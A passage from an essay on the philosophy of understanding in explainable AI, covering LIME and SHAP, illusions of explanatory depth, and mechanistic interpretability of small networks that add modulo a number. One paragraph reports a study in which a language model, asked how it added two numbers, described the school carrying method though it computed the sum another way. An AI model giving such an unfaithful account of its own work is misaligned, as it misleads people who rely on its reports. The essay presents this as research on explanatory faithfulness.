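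His criticism of trial and error applies to large models but not small ones. Nadia could learn that the drugs matter only together by entering a dose of 0 for each in turn. If the record had three hundred entries, she couldn't try every combination, and would need some idea of how the model worked to know which ones to try.

### Fleisher's defence of LIME

Some critics think that post-hoc methods offer only rationalisations, like the respectable motive someone invents for what they have already done. As Fleisher reconstructs their argument, the simple model calculates its outputs differently from the opaque one, and its outputs sometimes differ too, so it probably doesn't provide much understanding. He accepts both premises. If a simple model always gave the same outputs as the opaque one, people could just use the simple one instead. But he denies that the conclusion follows, because idealized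 models in science also work differently from what they represent and still help people understand it.

Fleisher finds three benefits of scientific idealization in LIME:

- *Simplification.* A person could work through LIME's equation with pen and paper.
- *Flagging.* LIME treats some inputs as having no influence at all, as when it greys out most of a photograph. This draws attention to what makes no important difference.
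- *Focus.* LIME ignores large changes to the inputs even when they would affect the output. A loan applicant probably wants to know what a slightly higher income would do, so it is reasonable to leave out changes they could never make.

The argument succeeds against critics who think post-hoc methods can't work in principle. But the comparison with science is weakest for flagging. A physicist can correctly interpret the forces missing from a gas model because she knows that real molecules exert them. Nadia can't interpret LIME's zero weights this way because she doesn't know what the opaque model does. Suppose g scores a patient who takes neither drug. A small dose of either would change the score little, if at all, so LIME gives both drugs weights near zero. Nadia might conclude that the model ignores them, though a full dose of both would raise the score to 2.

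Fleisher treats the three benefits only as evidence that a misrepresentation is an idealization, and thinks we should also judge such models by how well they predict. He conceded in 2022 that successful uses might still be rare, partly because LIME and SHAP often seemed to disagree about which inputs mattered most. Our example shows that some of this disagreement may be only apparent. For g, LIME gives each drug a score of 2 and SHAP gives each a score of 1. Both are right, because LIME measures the effect of a small change in dose, while SHAP divides the prediction's difference from the baseline among the drugs.

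### When a simplification deceives

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a successful idealization from a deceptive one. In one of her examples, the Dutch health institute built a model in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. They later dropped the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. The ideal gas law is also false but is still acceptable, so falsehood alone can't explain why the nitrogen model wasn't.

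She proposes checking four things about a simplified model of an opaque one: what it is for, whether the kind of idealization suits that purpose, whether it passes tests based on the relevant standards, and whether users get an accurate impression of it. The purpose matters because people want different things from explanations. Leaving out a patient's age makes sense if Nadia wants to know what he could change, but it would mislead her if she wants to know why he got a high score and age was the main reason.

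For the tests, Sullivan starts from Michael Strevens's view that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference. She considers two main ways to apply it:

- *Map.* The simple model must give the same output as the opaque one for every input.
- *Elimination.* If we remove any of the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the opaque model must still reach the same decision.

Either test can be relaxed so that a model passes if it succeeds often enough. Sullivan reports that in a 2019 study the best method approached 85% agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often did worse. She suspects this is too low for anyone who wants to know what caused a decision. In 2024 she knew of no experiment that tested for elimination. But in 2020 researchers hid a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, which suggests that neither reliably passes that test. She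 concludes that both probably distort more than they should if their purpose is to isolate what makes a difference.

Elimination alone would not help Nadia. An explanation that credits both drugs and calls eye colour irrelevant passes for both f and g, because neither model uses eye colour. Map does better, because if she added up the credits to make a simple model, x1 + x2, it would match f everywhere but would be wrong about g whenever the patient took only one drug. Sullivan worries about map because two models can agree on every output for different reasons. They can, but if they agree on every possible input, they also agree on what would happen if any input were different. The worry is more serious when researchers have checked the agreement only on ordinary records.

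Sullivan suggests that model auditors might use several methods together, since a trick that works against one may not work against another. Someone who understood both LIME and SHAP could also infer from their different numbers for g that the score doesn't rise in simple proportion to the doses. Nadia might just see a contradiction. As Sullivan points out, many people who receive explanations of AI systems know little about how those systems work.

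### Understanding the model and understanding the patient

Suppose Nadia now understands the score well. She knows that the model is g and that deleting the painkiller from the record will lower the score to 0. She may still not know whether stopping the painkiller would make the patient safer. Perhaps many patients in the training data took it for pain from a stomach ulcer, and the ulcer caused the bleeding. If so, stopping the painkiller wouldn't heal the ulcer, even though deleting it from the record would lower the score.

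Understanding a model is therefore different from understanding the world with it. In John Greco's terms, the model is the object of understanding when Nadia asks why it gave this score, and the vehicle when she uses it to understand why the patient is likely to bleed. LIME's equation is a vehicle for understanding the opaque model, and it helps her understand the patient's risk only if that model is a good guide to bleeding.

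In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* and later work, Sullivan argues that people can use a model to understand the world even if the model is opaque. She thinks the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, and that the details of the model's inner workings matter less than the general features it relies on. Jensen (2026) explains in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that, on this view, the model can show only how the phenomenon might work until someone reduces the uncertainty. A doctor who had good evidence that the painkiller damages the stomach could therefore learn something about bleeding from a network whose weights nobody could follow.

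This usefully corrects the idea that Nadia's only problem is opacity, since she could follow every step of g and still know nothing about ulcers. But the two problems are connected, because people need some understanding of a model to find out which features it relies on before they can gather evidence about those features. Fleisher adds that the features may be too complicated for people to make sense of. Sullivan doesn't dismiss transparency. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that when mistakes would be more harmful, people need both stronger evidence about the link and a more transparent model.

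### A perfect model with a faithful explanation

By 2026, researchers in fields from neuroscience to economics were routinely using explanations of models to draw conclusions. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that improving the methods would not close the gap between explaining a model and explaining the world. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation can be faithful to the model, but neither shows whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin support this with three cases.

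The first is a 2021 study of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Some of the regions that drove their predictions were outside the lungs, at the edges of the image or on the markers that show left and right. The researchers confirmed this by swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers predicted the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations were faithful to the networks, but the researchers could tell that the markers were irrelevant to the disease only because they knew about X-rays and lungs.

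Testing at new hospitals exposed the problem, but such testing might not always do so. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie differently on the table from healthy ones, and a network relies on their position. A network that relied on signs of disease instead would make the same predictions about every patient anyone could find. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to deliberately place a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, which they would think to do only if they already suspected that position was the problem.

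In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and relies on nothing spurious. Our example can illustrate it. The formula

h = ½[(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²]

gives the same score as g for any doses, because both simplify to 2·x1·x2. But someone who calculates h adds and subtracts the doses and squares the results, while someone who calculates g simply multiplies them. LIME and SHAP use only the outputs, so they give identical reports on both. A faithful account of every step would reveal the difference between the two models, but not which of them, if either, resembles what happens in the patient's body. Oh and Jin make the same point about explanations based on a network's internal circuits, which tell us more, but more about the network.

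A scientist might, by luck, have the model whose structure matches the world's, and her beliefs about that structure would then be true. Oh and Jin deny that these beliefs would be knowledge, because the other model would have given her equally good grounds for a false belief. She is like Rebecca, whose history book happened to be accurate. Kvanvig and Grimm might well disagree about whether she understands the phenomenon.

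Oh and Jin argue that if researchers tried to avoid the problem by allowing only models with the right causal structure, they would have to know that structure already, at least in outline, and so would be putting it into the model rather than discovering it there.

The argument is convincing, but most scientific evidence also depends on what we already know. A fingerprint can identify a burglar only because we know that people's fingerprints differ, and it is still good evidence. Oh and Jin allow that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis worth investigating, provided that existing theory, other evidence or a possible experiment gives people a reason to take it seriously. For example, if Nadia learns that the score depends on both drugs together, she can look up whether they are known to interact. If they are, she has a good reason to stop one of them, though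 that reason comes mostly from the studies of the drugs and not from the model.

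## People who think they understand and do not

Nadia, the doctor, might read the list of drugs beside her patient's score, feel that she understands the score, and look no further. Psychologists have found that people often feel they understand things they can't explain, including objects they use every day.

### Zips, helicopters and bicycles

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their first participants were 16 graduate students at Yale, and later experiments used other groups. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describe the procedure:

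1. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, and then rated their original understanding again.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and gave another rating.
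5. They read an expert's explanation and rated their original understanding a final time.

Ratings dropped sharply as the participants went through these stages, and many were shocked at how little they knew. For example, most people know that a helicopter's spinning blades lift it, and may feel that they understand most of how it flies until someone asks how the pilot makes a hovering helicopter fly forwards. The pilot changes the angle of each blade as it goes round, which tips the rotor forwards. People judge their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and recipes much more accurately.

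In a larger replication, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, 2023) asked 240 people online to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and rate all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell modestly, by about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes. In this and two further experiments, with 327 and 264 people, ratings of things that participants *hadn't* explained fell too. After trying to explain a zip, for instance, people said they knew less about how snow forms. So a lower rating may partly reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

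Researchers have to test people to find out how much they understand. In a 2006 experiment, people added the pedals, chain and missing parts of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle, then tried to pick the correct arrangement from four pictures. Many drew the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the cyclist steered.

| Participants | At least one mistake in drawing | At least one mistake in choosing | Rating before / after |
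|---|---|---|---|
| 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled | 44% | 40% | 4.6 / 4.5 |
| 94 similar people, told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% | 4.2 / 4.0 |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% | 5.4 / 5.6 |

The hint didn't help the second group, though its higher error rate was largely due to a different mix of men and women. The non-experts' ratings hardly changed, perhaps because nobody told them that their bicycles wouldn't work. People who rated themselves higher at the start did make fewer mistakes. The correlation was between −0.35 and −0.43 in all three groups, so the ratings accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in mistakes.

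### The feeling of understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Henk de Regt with arguing that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The bicycle drawings show why it isn't sufficient, since someone can be confident about how a bicycle works and still draw one that nobody could steer.

Understanding something doesn't require feeling that you understand it. An anxious student might be convinced that he is lost in mechanics, yet correctly say what will happen in every new case his teacher describes. It would be odd to say that he doesn't understand mechanics just because he lacks that feeling. An experienced mechanic may likewise diagnose her thousandth broken fuel pump without any sense of insight. The student is also a problem for Linda Zagzebski's view that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand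 it.

Ylikoski thinks the feeling is useful even though it is fallible, because it tells us when we know enough to stop looking. We could never finish investigating a can opener if we had to understand everything about it. But he lists four reasons, which he takes from Keil, why the feeling may come too early:

- *The object is in front of us.* We mistake what we could work out by looking at it for what we already know.
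- *Explanations have levels.* Once we see that the brakes stop the car, we may assume that we also know how the brakes work.
- *It is unclear where an explanation should end.* This makes it hard to check whether we have a complete one.
- *We seldom explain things.* We therefore have little experience of failing to.

All four could affect Nadia. The list of drugs is on her screen, and once she knows that the painkiller contributed to the score, she may think she knows how. She has no complete explanation to compare with the list, and her colleagues probably never ask her to explain a score.

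### Testing the users of AI explanations

Many studies of AI explanations have measured whether people feel they understand. *EUCA* (2021) describes a study in which 1,150 people used an online drawing game whose AI guessed what they had drawn. Those who were shown similar drawings as an explanation felt that they understood the AI better. More recently, *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested a tool that produces explanations on ten novices and ten experts, measuring its usability and their satisfaction. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a satisfied user may only think she understands the AI.

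Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth among people without technical training. They gave SHAP explanations, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers. The participants had to work out from these explanations how the model behaved in general. As in the experiments with zips, they thought they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

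*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) measured performance directly in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. They saw a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments from either two or eight features, and some also saw the weight it gave each feature. The models made identical predictions, so only the presentation differed. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow those estimates more closely. People who saw the weights of either model were worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as overvaluing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

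In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), over a thousand people studied examples of an image classifier's decisions, in most cases with a map of the parts of each image that had influenced the decision. They then predicted the classifier's decisions on new images without maps. The maps helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and when it sorted leaves that untrained people can't tell apart. They didn't help people predict when a classifier would make mistakes on a wide range of everyday photographs. Someone who judged such maps by the husky experiment alone would therefore overestimate how useful they are.

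*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether explanations help people notice a known weakness in a system that answers questions about images. The researchers chose images that the system answered correctly about in colour and incorrectly about in greyscale. Half of the 160 participants saw only the system's answers, and half also saw its explanations. All of them judged whether it could identify colours, shapes and materials. The explanations generally made people think the system more competent, whether or not it was, when they should have made it easier to notice that the greyscale version couldn't see colour.

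*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with an interface that let people ask questions about a model's loan decisions. The people who could ask questions understood the model better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the model too much, and adding a large language model to the conversational interface made this worse. The researchers suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth may be responsible.

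People can apparently understand a model better and still rely on it less well, so we can't infer that they understand it from how well they work with it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also describes a study of more than 1,500 people. Explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong, although people and AI together still did better than the AI alone. The survey warns that findings about trust, understanding and performance often conflict. We would expect such conflicts if the effect of an explanation depends on the model, the task and the person, but they also mean that no single experiment can establish that a method of explanation works.

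### A neuron that seemed to have one meaning

Researchers can have the illusion too. Neural networks consist of units called neurons, each of which produces a single activation. Researchers often try to find out what a neuron represents by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of doing this with Google's language model BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often had an obvious theme. But in a different collection of texts, the sentences that most strongly activated the same neuron could have a different, equally obvious theme. The same happened with *directions*, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' activations.

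They traced the illusion partly to the texts, since any one collection includes only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. If a collection contains many sentences about music and few about anything else that activates the neuron, the top ten may all be about music. The researcher is then right about those ten sentences but wrong about how the neuron would respond to others.

*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration, which means publishing a hypothesis and a plan for testing it before seeing the results, as a remedy for illusions among scientists. Someone who thinks a neuron represents music could write down which sentences from a new collection should activate it, and then check. This would expose the mistake with BERT, but a researcher can still draw the wrong conclusion from a successful prediction.

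Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A simplified example takes a number x and produces three activations:

a = x, b = 0, c = x

The network's output is y = 2b + c. It always equals x, because c equals x and b is always 0. The activation a has no effect on the output, but b would if it were not 0.

Suppose a researcher thinks the network represents x in the direction along which a and b increase equally. She runs it with x = 1, which gives activations of 1, 0 and 1. To test her hypothesis, she sets the value along that direction to what it is when x = 5, and changes nothing else. With x = 5, a is 4 higher and b is the same, so their average is 2 higher, and she adds 2 to each. The activations are now 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

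The network behaves exactly as if x were 5, as she predicted. But the direction she found works only because her intervention gives b a value it never has in normal use. If she changed a and b separately, she would find that changing a has no effect on the output. If she fixed c at 0 and ran the network normally, the output would no longer depend on x.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that some good explanations would also count as illusions by the paper's definition, and that the illusions it reported in real networks came from its training and evaluation setup. They may be right, but the small example doesn't depend on either point. In it, the researcher correctly predicts what her intervention will do but is still wrong about how the network normally produces its output.

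### What a passed test measures

A test that repeats the examples people have studied measures recall. Colin and colleagues avoided this by using new images, but new images aren't always enough. If a classifier is nearly always right, anyone who can recognise a dog can predict that it will label a picture of one "dog", without knowing anything about the classifier. A good test therefore needs inputs for which the model gives an output people wouldn't expect from their own knowledge of the subject, such as a husky in the snow that it labels a wolf.

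Prediction can also differ from what-if reasoning. Someone can predict a storm from a falling barometer without thinking that holding the needle still would prevent it. The two are closer for a model whose inputs we control, because asking what the score would be if the patient stopped one drug amounts to asking for the score on a different record. But the test must include such records. Nadia's patient had a score of 2·x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are his doses of the two drugs and 1 is a full dose. Suppose Nadia wrongly believes the score is x1 + x2, and every patient in the test takes either a full dose of both drugs or neither. She will predict 2 for patients who take both and 0 for those who take neither, and will be right every time.

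Even a perfect result on every possible record wouldn't show that she understands the steps the model uses to calculate the score, since different steps can give the same scores. To test whether she understands them, an experimenter would have to ask her what would happen if one of the steps changed.

Reductionists and ability theorists can agree on much of this. Ylikoski combines their views: understanding is an ability, but it consists of knowledge about what depends on what. He says people can demonstrate it by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it to others, and that in science the ability to explain is essential. Most of the experiments above tested only prediction or none of these. Alison Hills holds that someone who understands a thing must be able to explain it in her own words, so she would want to hear the participants' explanations as well as count their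 correct predictions.

If someone failed, Christoph Kelp could say they lacked the skill to use their knowledge, like the fire officer who had a head injury, while Hills would doubt that they understood. The two sides might also disagree about some people who pass. Suppose Nadia memorises that the score is 2 if the patient takes a full dose of both drugs, and 0 if he takes one or neither. She can answer any question about full doses, and a reductionist can say that she knows how the score depends on them. Hills would ask whether she could recognise a similar dependence elsewhere. An experimenter could test this by giving her some scores from a second model, in which alcohol and a sleeping pill affect the score only when taken together, and asking what would happen to a patient who gave up alcohol.

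## A small network that learned to add

Nadia could see only her model's inputs and scores. A researcher with a copy of a neural network can look up every number inside it, and mechanistic interpretability uses those numbers to explain how the network produces its outputs. One of the field's clearest successes concerns a network with a very simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

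The network is a one-layer transformer with a little over 200,000 weights, a tiny version of the kind of network behind chatbots. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so anyone with the weights can compute its answer to every one. The researchers trained it on 30% of the questions. It soon answered those correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, it became almost perfect on the rest too.

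By then the researchers could look up every weight, activation and answer, but they still had to work out how the network was adding.

### Adding on a dial

Clocks work modulo 12, so eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees around the dial, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The two angles add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

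The network also adds by combining rotations. Its activations represent an angle by the angle's cosine and sine, which are the two coordinates of a point on a circle. On the clock, the method works like this:

1. Turn each number into a point. The coordinates are −0.87 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.87 for 8.
2. Combine the points with two formulas from school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0 and 1, the coordinates of 90 degrees.
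3. Score each possible answer by turning back through its angle and taking the cosine of whatever angle is left. The right answer, 3, leaves no angle, so it gets the highest possible score of 1.

One dial isn't enough in practice, because the neighbouring answers 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers on a dial, the neighbours would score more than 0.998. The network therefore uses several dials on which the numbers have different spacings, and adds up the scores. Suppose the clock has a second dial with consecutive numbers 150 degrees apart:

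| Possible answer to 7 + 8 | First dial | Second dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The real network mainly uses five dials, on which consecutive numbers are about 45, 112, 131, 134 and 166 degrees apart. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

### The evidence for rotations

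Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's activations rise and fall regularly as the input numbers increase. The weights that encode the inputs significantly use only six of the 56 possible dials, and only five of these matter later on. The researchers then looked in the middle layer for the cosines and sines of the sum, and found weighted combinations of neurons that matched them closely. The formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. Most individual neurons also fitted a simple formula involving a single dial.

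Finally, they removed the five dials, and the network did no better than chance. When they instead removed everything at the other frequencies, it did slightly better than before. An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, as it did with the three-activation network that misled a researcher, but these results agree with the evidence from the weights and the unaltered activations.

The researchers also replaced the network's final scores with the five-dial formula, which accounted for 95% of their variation. The measured error fell by about four-fifths, which suggests that the remaining 5% is mostly noise. The formula isn't an exact description of the network, since the formula adds slightly better.

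Understanding the mechanism let the researchers explain the sudden improvement during training. They measured the dials separately from the rest of the network and found that the rotations had developed gradually, well before the network began to succeed on new questions. The jump came as training removed the remaining memorised answers. The test results alone would have given no reason to suspect any of this.

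### The Clock and the Pizza

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar method in a network of a different design. But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that even networks much like the original can add in another way. When they trained a standard transformer to add modulo 59, it used the method above, which they call the Clock. The Clock uses attention to multiply its inputs. When they held the attention pattern constant, the network used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

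The Pizza also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the point halfway between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225 degrees, half of 450. Other pairs that add up to 3, such as 1 and 2 or 6 and 9, have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and the network compensates by using several circles.

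This weakness helped the researchers tell the methods apart. In a Pizza network, but not a Clock network, the score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, and the networks differed as expected. When the researchers isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores. The Clock formula still accounted for 75%, so someone who had thought only of the Clock might have been fairly satisfied with the wrong explanation.

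Some networks used several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used more complicated methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that such networks share a more abstract algorithm. If that is right, the Clock and the Pizza may be the same method when described abstractly, even though their details differ. Those details still matter for predicting which inputs will cause trouble.

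### The level in the middle

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a paradox. Researchers know every part of a neural network and can measure or change any of it with perfect precision, yet they don't understand the network. A physicist with comparable access could see and move every atom.

Before anyone discovered the rotations, a researcher studying the network that adds was like the engineer who could print out every weight and still not know why the output was "dog". One might argue that because she already had all the low-level knowledge, the understanding she later gained must have been something other than knowledge.

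The conclusion doesn't follow, because she may have lacked knowledge of another kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a machine: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, and how its hardware or circuitry carries this out. The researcher knew that the network added modulo 113, and she knew every arithmetic operation it performed. She didn't know the algorithm, including the fact that the network adds by combining rotations. A reductionist can say that this knowledge was all she lacked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves describe the gap as incomplete "scientific knowledge" of the system.

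An anti-reductionist might object that the truth about rotations follows from the weights, so someone who knows the weights already knows it. But people can know the axioms of geometry without knowing every theorem. A perfect logician who deduced everything that follows from the weights would know about the rotations, but also countless useless truths, such as the average of the weights in some row. To understand the network, she would have to see that the rotations explain its answers and the average doesn't. A reductionist can count this as knowledge too, since Kelp's account includes knowing which truths explain which.

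The anti-reductionist can still appeal to the example of the boy whose house burned down. Someone might likewise read that the network uses trigonometry, believe it on the researchers' authority, and have no idea what would happen if they removed a dial. The network doesn't strengthen that argument, but it does show that a person can gain understanding without new observations. With the fire, there was always some further fact about wires or timber to discover, whereas the researchers already had all the data and needed to find the pattern in it.

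### Short descriptions and short proofs

Daniel Wilkenfeld argued in 2019 that understanding is closely related to compression. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's summary, we understand a set of observations if we have a shorter description from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. Unlike the average of a row of weights, the fact that the network adds by using rotations meets this standard.

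What we understand depends on what we compress. The rule "add and keep the remainder" replaces a table of 12,769 answers, but it would do the same for any device that adds modulo 113. The 512 neurons in the network's middle layer produce about 6.5 million activations across all the questions. The five dials briefly describe most of these too, so they help us understand how the network gets its answers as well as what they are.

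Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A person must also be able to use the short description. A reductionist can therefore treat compression as a guide to which truths are worth knowing. Hills could reply that someone who can't unpack the description doesn't yet understand.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the length of proofs to study the same connection. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and then tried to prove how often each network was right. The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences, which requires no understanding. A shorter proof has to cover many sequences at once, which requires a reason to treat them alike.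 The mechanism provides this reason, because the networks give much more weight to larger numbers and copy whichever number gets the most weight, so the order of the numbers hardly matters.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Divide the network into its main parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

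The guarantee falls even though the networks are the same, because a proof must assume the worst about whatever it leaves unexplained, and small unexplained errors accumulate. We therefore have to consider a proof's length together with its guarantee, since a proof can be very short if it only guarantees that a network is right at least 0% of the time. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to stronger guarantees, and that shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding.

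This is a good way to measure how much an explanation does, but not how well a person understands it. A computer can check every line of a short proof, and someone can understand a network well without being able to prove anything about it. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi still think the approach is promising, but they say nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

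### Getting the steps right

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate results at each layer closely match the model's activations. The Clock is explanatorily faithful to the network that adds modulo 113, but not to a Pizza network, even if the two networks give the same answers.

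A language model's own explanation of its arithmetic may also fail this test. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, separately from learning to add.

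The school method gives the right answer, so the model's explanation matches its output. But someone who believed the explanation would be wrong about how the model adds. If the path for the last digit stopped working, they wouldn't know to expect answers of roughly the right size with the wrong last digit.

Explanatory faithfulness isn't enough for a good explanation either. A record of every calculation the network performs on 60 + 70 matches its activations exactly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that such a record is typically neither concise nor illuminating.

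They describe the purpose of explanation differently in their two papers. In one they write that "the epistemic aim of science is to understand phenomena", and in the other that "explanations aim at knowledge". A reductionist would see no conflict between them. An anti-reductionist could say that an explanation supplies knowledge, and that people come to understand when they grasp it. The first paper is closer to the anti-reductionist view, because it calls explanations "vehicles for understanding". But neither paper discusses whether grasping is more than knowing. Their definition of explanatory faithfulness doesn't depend on the answer, since it concerns how well an explanation fits a network and doesn't mention the person who uses it.

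### Forty-five thousand explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a model has only one ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, and that a faithful explanation approximates it. Adapting an argument for believing successful scientific theories, they argue that it would be a miracle if an explanation correctly predicted the activations at every layer, and the effects of interventions, without being approximately true. That is a fair reason to believe in the five dials, but it doesn't show that only one explanation could be so successful.

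Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual standards pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough for them to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers looked for explanations built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, in two ways:

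- They tried every part of the network by itself. Of these parts, 85 gave all the right answers, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, making more than 45,000 in total.
- They started with two ways of building "exclusive or" from gates and looked for neurons that responded to interventions in the same way as the gates. They found perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though there was no clear further drop beyond four functions.

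One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If we treat 0 as "off" and anything higher as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we treat only 2 as "on", it computes AND. These interpretations don't really conflict, because both roughly describe a neuron that computes the sum. Some of the 45,000 explanations may be compatible in this way, although Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

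Other conflicts are harder to dismiss. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work on modular addition to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of a list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that another team later proposed a mechanism for the same model that is inconsistent with the one in that paper. If the evidence supports both equally well, someone who believes the right one is right only by luck, as Rebecca was with her history book.

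Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend choosing between such explanations by their virtues. A good explanation should be simple, cover many cases with the same principles, succeed on new data, and be hard to adjust to fit whatever turns up. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity will decide the choice, and ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. That seems a fair objection to relying on simplicity alone. New data could still help, since the Clock and the Pizza also looked alike until researchers tested where they should differ.

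In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and different divisions suit different purposes. This pluralism is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the results for "exclusive or", because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the method of simplification fixed. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them help people predict and control the network. But someone who wants to understand the network still has reason to ask whether the explanations predict the same results for interventions nobody has tried.

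### Whether to explain whole networks

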